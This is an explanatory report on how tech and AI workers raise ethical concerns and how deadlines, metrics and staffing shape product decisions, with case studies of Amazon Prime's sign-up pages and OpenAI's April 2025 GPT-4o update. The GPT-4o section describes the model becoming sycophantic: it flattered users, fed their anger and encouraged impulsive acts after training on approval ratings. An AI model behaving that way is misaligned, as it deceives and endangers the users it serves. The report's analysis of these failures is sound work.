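The game eased these limits because the players had nothing at stake. One man told his colleagues for the first time that he had worked with a robot that killed its operator, although the team often discussed safety. The lack of stakes also made the conversations unlikely to affect real products. A participant who had attended similar training said that people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects.

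Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that such games change products directly. They are more hopeful that the games will help players find out who shares their concerns, and one participant said the game showed her who her allies were. The researchers had no evidence on whether these alliances led to anything. All four teams had discussed AI ethics before, and many others refused to take part because their work was sensitive, so a typical product team may well be less open than these.

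### How often speaking up works

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* gives some numbers on what happens when people speak up. Of the 217 software practitioners surveyed, 123 said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. The researchers asked this group what they had been able to do about them:

- 75 of 123 (61 percent) felt that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues.
- 30 of 121 (25 percent) could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem.
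- 23 of 122 (19 percent) rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
- 31 of 116 (27 percent) said that giving their views rarely or never influenced the final product.

This is more encouraging than the engineers' stories, probably in part because the studies recruited differently. Widder and colleagues asked for people who had an ethical concern to report, while this survey paid members of an online research panel about 11 euros an hour. Only 18 of the 123 said their employer's software had several ethical issues, so many may have been thinking of minor problems that were easy to raise.

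Respondents who often gave their views to senior colleagues were also more likely to say that their views influenced the product. Speaking up often may give people more influence, but the researchers also take seriously the possibility that people stop speaking up when their managers ignore them. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Surprisingly, women were more likely than men, and Black respondents more likely than white respondents, to feel that their employer valued their opinions. Women also shared their views with senior colleagues more often, and Black respondents more often reported influencing the product. The ability to intervene varied with nationality and country of residence.

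These results don't show that women and Black practitioners generally have an easier time getting colleagues to listen. After the first round of the survey, the researchers recruited more women, people of colour and people from poorer regions. This improved the overall balance but produced two large clusters: white men from the Global North made up 29 percent of the final sample, and Black women from the Global South made up 28 percent. Comparing women with men, or Black with white respondents, therefore largely means comparing workplaces in different parts of the world.

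The researchers suggest that much of the pattern reflects two influences in South Africa, where many of the respondents live. One is the country's corporate governance rules, which give weight to employees and communities as well as shareholders. The other is ubuntu, a philosophy of shared responsibility. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey measured neither influence. The sample was also not random, because panel members chose to take part. Some may have rushed through the survey for the money, and most questions were optional. The researchers did exclude people who failed checks on their attention and basic technical knowledge.

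### Escalating and refusing

A practitioner who gets nowhere with the team can go to someone with more authority, since leaders have a great deal of influence over products. In the survey by Miklian and Hoelscher, 81 percent of developers said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder affected product design "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Because of this influence, the person hearing the complaint may also be the one who wanted the feature.

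Escalation can go badly even when the practitioner proposes a solution. One of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed had to build a feature that rounded property coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, suggested that the system return "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager then reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

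A pleasant workplace can make it easier or harder to raise a concern. Some respondents said trust and open-door policies helped them speak up, but others found a friendly boss harder to confront. One interviewee said working remotely helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Refusal can be hidden or open. A respondent whose employer wanted to get past spam filters deliberately built a poor version. This avoids a confrontation, but it deceives the employer, who never learns that anyone objects and may ask a more willing colleague to fix the work.

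Asking for a different project is more honest and often fairly safe. Rob Howard, a developer who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that many organisations will agree to such requests. One engineer's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. But reassignment usually requires a company with several projects, and seniority helps. It also eases the practitioner's conscience more than it helps the people the product affects. One respondent wrote, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

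An ultimatum can make managers reconsider the product itself. An engineer who worked on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. His position was strong because the possible harm was death and he objected to one update, not the whole business. A designer who threatened to resign over a consent box would probably have less success.

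### Leaving

Most of the engineers who resigned did so after other approaches had failed. Resigning ends a practitioner's part in the harm but also any influence over the product. One contractor who had turned down a contract later learned that the company had hired someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the contract and do the job badly.

Some departures seem to have stopped a project. The engineer who had proposed limits on employee tracking resigned, and he heard that the client then cancelled the work. Another interviewee had been the only person on a project with serious software skills and doubted that the others could launch it. Resignation therefore seems most effective when the person is hard to replace, and someone in that position also has the most to gain from giving an ultimatum before resigning.

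Some practitioners can leave a job over a concern more easily than others. One interviewee could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Raising a concern can also make people miserable well before they leave or lose a job. The engineer in the flood insurance case, who quit several jobs over ethical concerns, said he had once been so distraught that he threw up in the car park before work. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after a complaint failed.

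Some practitioners try to avoid ethical concerns at work by choosing employers carefully. One engineer who had left the weapons industry asked about projects and customers in job interviews, and considered moving because so many local jobs involved defence contracts. Screening employers is easier than resigning, but an employer usually won't know why an applicant lost interest.

### Organising and going public

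A manager can replace one designer more easily than a whole team. One interviewee thought a threat to leave would work much better if the company stood to lose "a big chunk of employees". Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that finding others who share a concern can also keep an employee from seeming like a "complainer".

Few of the engineers had got that far. One had tried to organise a union alone. Another used the employee directory to find like-minded colleagues and set up ethics reading and discussion groups. The groups made people feel less isolated, which matters given how distressing some of them found the experience. But such groups don't necessarily change a product. A respondent who had started a similar group and raised concerns with executives left the company after seeing no progress.

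Widder and colleagues conclude that research and training should focus less on helping practitioners spot problems and more on helping them build the power to solve them, especially together. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) similarly argues that researchers' usual response, designing another tool, doesn't address unequal power or business priorities. This argument is strong for concerns about a company's whole business, which one person is unlikely to change. It is weaker for something like the consent box, where the designer may need only a good argument and a product manager willing to listen.

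Going public is usually the riskiest choice, partly because legal protection for whistleblowers varies. One interviewee asked for documents about a system he thought would break the rules, intending to take them to the FBI, but never went through with it. Well-known practitioners face risks too. Timnit Gebru, a specialist in AI ethics, left Google after raising concerns about the bias and environmental impact of ever larger language models.

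In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies organised and spoke publicly on a much larger scale. In July, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

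Two senior researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning while remaining at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling systems much more capable than people. Employees rarely say such things about their own company's work under their own names. It probably helped that both were senior and that Anthropic's leaders had long warned about similar dangers.

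Coxon also thought that colleagues who share his fears stay because they believe no rival would be as responsible, so their company had better get there first. The contractor who regretted walking away from a job had reasoned similarly. The argument can be correct for one person or one company, but if every company accepts it, none of them slows down.

The disagreement between staff and leaders had grown by November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that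 could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since a company also has to train and use its models carefully.

Because the sources were anonymous, it is impossible to tell how many employees share these fears. The companies' answers are also hard to judge from outside. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that after Anthropic's stock market listing that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to bend to "either business or political pressure". The employees doubt whether executives would keep such a promise if a delay meant losing customers to a rival.

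## How deadlines, metrics and staffing shape ethical decisions

A team can agree with an ethical concern and still not act on it. Suppose the shop's designer objects to the pre-ticked box four days before launch, and the product manager agrees with her. Changing the page would mean testing the checkout again, but the only tester is busy with the payment system. The manager has also promised 5,000 new subscribers by the end of the quarter. The team launches with the box still ticked, although the manager sincerely believes that the team takes consent seriously.

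Outcomes like this seem to be common in AI companies. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that responsible AI work often loses priority to other AI development. This is a count of papers, so it doesn't measure how often a particular concern does. Many participants in these studies worked on responsible AI, and specialists tend to think their company neglects their subject. But the complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025 and at many kinds of companies, so it probably reflects more than a few disappointed employees.

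### Policies that don't reach the product

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how this happens inside technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former AI ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The paper uses pseudonyms for participants.

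They explain what they heard as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its teams do. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. A school principal, for example, can announce a new way of teaching but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers use it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later pointed out that people can also follow a policy without achieving its purpose. At the shop, the team might launch the checkout page without reading the company's rule on consent, or it might complete a consent review without checking whether the box is ticked by default.

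Most of the ethics workers found product teams friendly and willing to help, but the workers lacked the authority to require changes and the money to pay for them. A former engineer said no vice-president wanted to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Siva, a director at a large company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said a small team couldn't keep auditing every product and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

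The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms about responsible AI or AI ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company, though this is a tiny sample.

Earlier work put more weight on beliefs. In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd argued that three attitudes common in the industry work against "ethics owners", the people whose job is to handle ethics inside technology companies. The attitudes are, roughly, that technology can solve social problems, that talent earns people the right to decide, and that the market is the best judge of a product. According to Deng and colleagues, the 2019 study also found companies telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful bias. Such attitudes could explain why leaders give ethics workers so little authority,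 but a company whose leaders didn't hold them would still have launch dates and sales targets.

### Deadlines

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said leaders often set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. The product manager has to fit the work into the time available. A broken payment button will stop the launch because customers couldn't buy anything, but a pre-ticked box won't, because the page still works. Unless the company requires someone to resolve ethical concerns before launch, resolving them is among the easiest tasks to drop. Sam, who had worked at a big technology company, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams might tell her, "We don't have time for this".

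Acting on a concern also gets harder as the deadline approaches. Ethics workers had good experiences when teams consulted them early, because a suggestion could still change the project's direction. But teams often came to them after training a model, when a remedy might require new data. Gabriel, who reviewed projects at a large company, thought most of the irritation with his work would disappear if teams came earlier. One likely reason they didn't is that few of the companies required early consultation.

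A team that is short of time may launch without checking for bias or do only a quick check. In studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners said a lack of time had limited them to superficial tests for bias. A quick test can find an obvious problem, but it also lets the team say it tested for bias, which may discourage anyone from looking again.

Teams can also promise to fix the problem after launch, which is often reasonable because software is easy to update. But by then the team has another deadline, and the fix has to compete with new features. Practitioners in Malone-Gawu's study similarly described how their intentions to design responsibly weakened over time under vague policies and rapid development cycles.

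More time wouldn't solve everything. In *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace*, Gorichanaz (2025) analysed the experiences of 14 UX professionals in the United States and identified five kinds of workplace situations that get in the way of designing for users' needs. They include "Moving Fast and Breaking Things", "Competing Visions" and "Sidestepping Responsibility". The situations differ in clarity of vision as well as speed, so an extra month might not help a team whose managers can't agree on what they are building.

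### Targets and tests

Many companies choose a North Star metric, a headline number such as revenue or monthly users, and give each team smaller targets that contribute to it. Managers judge employees partly by how much they raise that number. The shop's product manager therefore sees a proposal to untick the box as a proposal to miss the target, and accepting it could hurt the manager's chances of promotion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job.

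Targets also affect how much evidence each side of a dispute needs. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He didn't see anyone produce such evidence while he was there, and the company's data systems weren't set up to find it. Any drop in engagement from a restriction would have shown up in the figures almost immediately, but the team would have had to forecast the harm. Without that evidence, the company carried on as before.

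An A/B test can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Quin and colleagues found that published tests rarely track unwanted effects, and even a team that measures the right thing can miss a harm that affects few people. Suppose 10,000 customers see the ticked box, and 100 who don't read the language well become two points less satisfied on a ten-point scale. If nobody else minds, the average falls by only 0.02 points, and the team will probably dismiss the difference as chance. A two-week test might also end before customers have received enough emails to complain. To catch either problem, the team would have to plan to look at smaller groups or follow customers for longer.

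Several ethics workers tried to create metrics. Someone had advised Dave that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness would change everything. But when ethics workers introduced engineers to software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no good answer. Ali and colleagues worry that companies will spend time trying to measure something that may not be measurable instead of adopting practices that would probably help. That risk is real, but an imperfect number may still get more attention than a concern with no number.

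Some product teams also expected fairness work to make their models less accurate. Dave often heard this fear but said that accuracy didn't fall in practice. He may have been lucky, or have noticed his successes more than his failures, but a team could find out by measuring its model's accuracy before and after the change.

### Staffing and automated review

Someone also needs time to investigate a concern. If a dataset is biased, the company may have to pay for new data, relabel the old data or assign an engineer to test the model. Ethics teams without a budget for this sometimes asked the product team to pay, even though the work might delay that team's launch.

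Deng and colleagues report severe understaffing across many studies, especially in design, policy and user-facing jobs. Companies tend to assign engineers to building the main model first. The remaining staff take on work beyond their own jobs, and many burn out. The reviewers cite a 2021 study by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, among other evidence, to show that responsible AI jobs are insecure and that coworkers avoid the work because other projects have more resources. A shortage of people can therefore make it harder to recruit more. In some studies, including Rakova's, practitioners won support by pointing to long-term benefits such as customer trust and lower legal risk. But a company persuaded by this argument may do only as much as its reputation requires.

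Some companies now use AI for part of their reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on internal documents to describe a plan to automate up to 90 percent of the company's risk assessments. Previously, Meta's reviewers had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills out a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new kinds of risk or those for which the team requests human review.

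Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions in areas such as risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. The questionnaire may be a bigger weakness than the AI, because a team that hasn't noticed a problem is unlikely to describe it.

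In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and said technology could now handle routine processes, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. At least 100 employees lost their jobs or moved to other ones, according to New York Times sources cited in CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, makes the company's case for the change in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours on forms. He says AI now does a first pass in most cases, and experts check its work. It also looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. If this works, it would help with one of the main difficulties ethics workers described,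 because problems take less work to fix before the product is finished. But Protti doesn't say how many problems the system catches or misses.

Meta has published more about AI in content moderation, which is a different task. It said its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting against posts that break its rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports employees' complaints that AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams had lost half their staff. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on difficult cases.

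AI also creates more work to review. Changes to Meta's code rose by 220 percent in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by 36 percent. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40 percent. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) reports these figures from a Reuters investigation. Incidents grew at about the same rate as features, so the figures don't show that automated review made products riskier, but users still experienced more incidents in total.

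### Reorganisations and layoffs

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed described frequent reorganisations, which companies justify as a way to respond quickly to new needs. One intern had three bosses in three months and had trouble finding out what colleagues had already tried. If a designer spends months persuading a manager to take consent seriously and the company then moves that manager to another team, the replacement won't have heard the designer's arguments and may not know that anyone promised to untick the consent box.

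Large reorganisations and layoffs continued in 2026. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). These were general cuts, but they could still have separated people with concerns from colleagues who had agreed to help.

Other changes affected people responsible for ethics and safety. In August, OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes (Dent, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, 2026). Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026). Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from its research lab, DeepMind, to its global affairs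 organisation, which is closer to lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026).

Disbanding or moving a team that assesses models doesn't prove that a company now checks them less carefully. Other employees can take over a disbanded team's work, and a team outside the research lab might find it easier to criticise the lab. How well the company checks its models depends on who now does the assessments, how early they see a new model and whether they can delay its release.

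### Personal influence and personal risk

Ethics workers who can't order a change have to persuade people. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to establish new practices without much support from the organisation. One of them, Dave, found out which members of a team had the most influence before presenting results, and made sure they would attend. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Ayesha needed engineers' help but had to avoid messaging them too often.

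This can work well with a sympathetic team. But ethics workers sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, and those teams may have needed the most help. Two teams with the same problem could therefore release quite different products because one happened to include someone who cared.

It also puts individuals at risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower if a serious problem surfaced near a launch. He would have had no protection. He said ethics workers often have to tell a team to stop a launch even though they aren't senior enough to make that decision.

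Several interviewees thought that raising concerns was riskier for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination. She felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, and she had to answer hostile comments graciously. The interviews show that some ethics workers expect companies to punish people who raise concerns, and this expectation may be enough to keep others quiet. The interviews can't show how often such punishment happens.

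### Competition

The shop's manager might also worry about rivals. If every other shop ticks the box, a shop that unticks it will build its mailing list more slowly. The manager could sincerely want the practice to end and still wait for the others to go first. If all the managers think this way, every shop keeps the box ticked even though none of the managers likes it. A law that applied to every shop would remove this reason for waiting.

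Competition often adds to the other pressures. Allyn and Bond list growing competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI among the reasons for Meta's faster reviews. The Straits Times reported that Meta was also trying to catch up with the leading AI developers, and planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI in 2026 while it cut staff.

Competition can help too. In two studies that Deng and colleagues review, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. This is most likely when the people affected are customers and can see the problem. Job applicants whom an AI tool ranks unfairly are in a weaker position, because the employer buys the tool and the applicants may never learn that it exists.

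### Start-ups, large firms and changes since 2023

Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, practitioners in small businesses and start-ups saw the value of checking their models for bias, but had little time for it because they were struggling to keep their businesses alive. A company with six months of money left can't easily spend two months collecting better data, and it probably has no ethics team to ask.

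At the large companies that Ali and colleagues studied, which had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, a product manager could work without ever meeting the ethics team. In a start-up of ten people, a designer might persuade the founder over lunch, but if the founder disagreed, there might be nobody else to ask.

Conditions have improved in some companies. Earlier studies mostly described individuals who pursued responsible AI on their own initiative. Since 2023, researchers have found more people in dedicated roles, including engineers, designers and policy analysts. More companies also have regular procedures for fairness testing, and some teams now consider bias while still defining the problem. A few practitioners have performance targets that include documenting how well a model works, so this work can help their careers.

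These changes address several weaknesses that ethics workers described. But practitioners in the most recent studies still reported far fewer staff for responsible AI than for building models. The papers in the review also predate Meta's cuts to its risk staff and the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Google.

### When a manager is right to overrule a concern

Launching quickly can be the right choice, though interviews with ethics workers naturally make product managers look like obstacles. Every week that a benefits website is late, claimants wait longer for money. A manager may also know about downsides that the person raising the concern doesn't see, including harm to users who have nobody to speak for them. Some concerns are mistaken. The intern's team, for example, may have failed to prove that the platform caused harm because it caused less than they feared.

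An outsider may be unable to tell a justified trade-off from a neglected concern, because in both cases someone objected and the product launched anyway. The best evidence would be a record, written before the launch, of who might suffer and how badly, what the downsides of a delay would be, and which alternatives the team considered. A justification that the manager writes after a scandal is much weaker evidence.

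It would also help to know whether the manager demanded equally good evidence from both sides. A company that launches a feature in the hope of more revenue, but requires proof of harm before restricting it, isn't weighing the revenue against the harm. It would be another good sign if the team checked for the harm after launch and made any fix it had promised.

It may be hard to tell from one decision whether a manager weighed an ethical concern or responded to a deadline, so researchers could compare many decisions. If managers accepted most serious concerns and rejected most trivial ones, they would seem to be using judgment. If they rejected both equally often whenever a launch was near, the deadline would probably explain their decisions better than their reasons did. Interview studies rarely contain enough information for this comparison, partly because researchers tend to interview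 the people whose concerns were rejected.

The shop's manager could provide some of this evidence in a few lines. The manager might write that the box will stay ticked for one month, after which the team will ask a sample of new subscribers whether they meant to sign up, and will untick the box if more than one in twenty say no. The designer might still think it wrong to sign anyone up that way. But if the team did the survey and acted on the answers, she couldn't fairly say that the manager had ignored her.

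## Product decisions documented in court files and company accounts

Companies rarely publish what their managers wrote before a launch. Outsiders mostly see these records when a lawsuit forces a company to hand them over, or when the company decides to explain a public mistake. Records of this kind from Amazon, OpenAI and Twitter show employees losing an argument, managers overruling a vague unease, and a complaint that changed a product. They have limits as research evidence, because the two sides in a lawsuit are trying to win and a company explaining its own mistake is partly trying to regain trust.

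### Amazon Prime's sign-up and cancellation pages

Amazon Prime is a subscription that includes fast delivery and video streaming. In 2023 it cost Americans $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and the fees brought in $25 billion annually. Many members begin with a free trial that becomes a paid subscription unless they cancel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it signed people up without their knowledge. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) quotes many internal Amazon messages, but it presents only the agency's side, and the public version blacks out most of Amazon's figures.

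Customers paying for something else saw a page with a large orange button labelled, for example, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, even if the customer then abandoned the purchase. To decline, customers had to find a smaller blue link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price was in small print at the bottom. The FTC calls these designs dark patterns. They are also called deceptive design patterns, meaning interfaces that steer users into choices they did not intend.

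Amazon's Shopping Design Organization studied "mistaken signups" to Prime from 2016 on, using complaints and sessions in which researchers watched people shop. Amazon also surveyed people who cancelled, and some said they had never meant to join. In 2018 a project inside the Prime organisation found that the orange button didn't make clear what customers were signing up for and that people missed the link to decline.

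The project team then tested a clearer page on a small share of American customers. The button mentioned a free trial, the link read "No Thanks", and the price was easier to see. Subscriptions fell. When executives met that September, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent unintended ones. Shopping Design, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed, wanted the changes. Prime opposed them, and Amazon judged that group largely by its number of subscribers. Prime ended the project because it controlled the pages.

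Shopping Design appealed to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president who, according to the FTC, had authority over both groups. In June 2019 he told Prime to improve the pages as much as it could "while not hurting signups".

Hardly any effective fix could have met that condition. Suppose 100 customers join, ten of them by accident. A change that prevented every accident and put nobody else off would cut sign-ups to 90, and so would look like a failure on Prime's metric. Amazon's leaders could reasonably have worried that a clearer page would also put off people who would have liked Prime, but they couldn't tell from the number of sign-ups which customers they were losing. They would have learned more from a survey of new members, like the shop manager's.

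In 2020, the designers came closest to getting the changes they wanted. Prime employees wrote a memo arguing that Amazon had built up a "clarity debt", and asked whether leaders would accept an initial drop in membership to start reducing it. One employee wrote to Jamil Ghani, the vice-president who ran Prime, that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. Neil Lindsay, the executive with the most responsibility for Prime, agreed to support the changes. That September, Amazon replaced the link with a "No thanks" button, moved the price out of the small print and relabelled the orange button.

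By November, the changes had put Prime on course to miss its financial goals. In December, Lindsay and Ghani met other leaders and made the return to the old design permanent. A group of employees asked Ghani to urgently reconsider. In January, Ghani told Lindsay that the September changes had been close to the "minimum bar" of what they had wanted to improve, but had significantly hurt the business.

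According to the FTC, Lindsay defended the old pages by telling designers that people who joined Prime without knowing it would discover what a great service it was and stay. Some probably did, but an internal memo had warned that customers who never noticed the charge could go through several billing cycles without using any benefits.

The FTC alleges that Amazon tried clearer pages four times between 2018 and 2021 and undid them each time. But its detailed account is more varied, describing a small test in 2018, a veto in 2019, a launch and reversal in 2020, and a decision in 2021 to make changes after all.

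Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the online cancellation process, which Amazon called Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Clicking "End Membership" only started this process. Amazon measured Iliad's success by how many cancellations it prevented, without distinguishing customers who changed their minds from those who got lost. Evidence in the court file suggests that many got lost or gave up, because they didn't use Prime at all in the 90 days after failing to cancel.

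Outside pressure seems to have achieved what the designers couldn't. In early 2021 Lindsay wrote to Ghani that he might come to the same decision again, but that the press was interested and regulators might act. The FTC demanded information in March, and Amazon's leaders decided on changes in or soon after a meeting in May. Amazon didn't shorten the American cancellation process until 2023, a few months before the FTC sued.

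Amazon disputes much of this. Several employees testified that few customers joined by accident, and the executives testified that they had constantly worked to improve the service and didn't consider the pages deceptive. Amazon's experts gave evidence that customers understood the designs, which other subscription services also use. Customers could also cancel by phone, chat or email. One of Amazon's lawyers told the jury that the FTC was objecting to formatting, such as fonts and button sizes, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. That argument is weak because Amazon's own tests had shown that such details changed how many people joined.

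Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington accepted part of the FTC's case before the trial. In his *Order* (2025) of 17 September, he ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before showing them Prime's terms. He found enough evidence on both sides for a jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. He also ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon, because they had authority over the pages and had repeatedly received reports of the problem. He left Grandinetti's liability to the jury, partly because Prime didn't report to him directly until 2021.

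Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case two days after opening statements, before the jury reached a verdict, as Ho reported in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* (2025). The FTC said this included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms plainly, and make cancelling easy. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had already made changes that the FTC demanded, according to HomePage News. Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

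The number of people who joined Prime by accident is still unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (2025) reports that an FTC lawyer told the jury Amazon had enrolled more than 35 million people without their consent. When the FTC announced the settlement, it used the same number for everyone affected by either unwanted enrolment or trouble cancelling. The refunds won't settle the question, because Amazon pays them automatically to customers who met certain conditions, including light use of Prime, and some of those customers joined on purpose. Amazon had paid over $845 million by September 2026, according to the FTC, and will continue paying until April 2027 under a revised order.

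### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some asked it for advice on very personal matters.

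The fullest account of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. In part of its training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of scores, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

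Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the testers named it as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. In Boyd and Shilton's terms, the testers had recognised that something was wrong but hadn't particularized it. They couldn't tell the people deciding on the launch who might get hurt or how.

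The evidence for launching looked much firmer. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned from this training to win approval through flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test. The testers' unease was vaguer but valuable because it didn't come from those ratings.

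OpenAI noticed its mistake quickly. It monitored the new version for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, published on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one that followed to a good engineering report on a service failure.

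The longer account led to several changes in the release process. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The promise therefore gives testers' doubts more weight in release decisions than they had in April.

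How useful this will be depends on how often the testers are right. GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and OpenAI doesn't mention how testers felt about the others. If they had doubts about all five, and four turned out fine, giving them a veto would have delayed four good updates to stop one bad one. That might still be worthwhile for a product with so many users, but the choice would be harder than it seems from the April case alone.

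OpenAI also leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and how large the favourable results were. Its admission that it overruled its testers is fairly credible because the admission is embarrassing. Readers have less reason to rely on its promises about future launches.

### Twitter's image-cropping model

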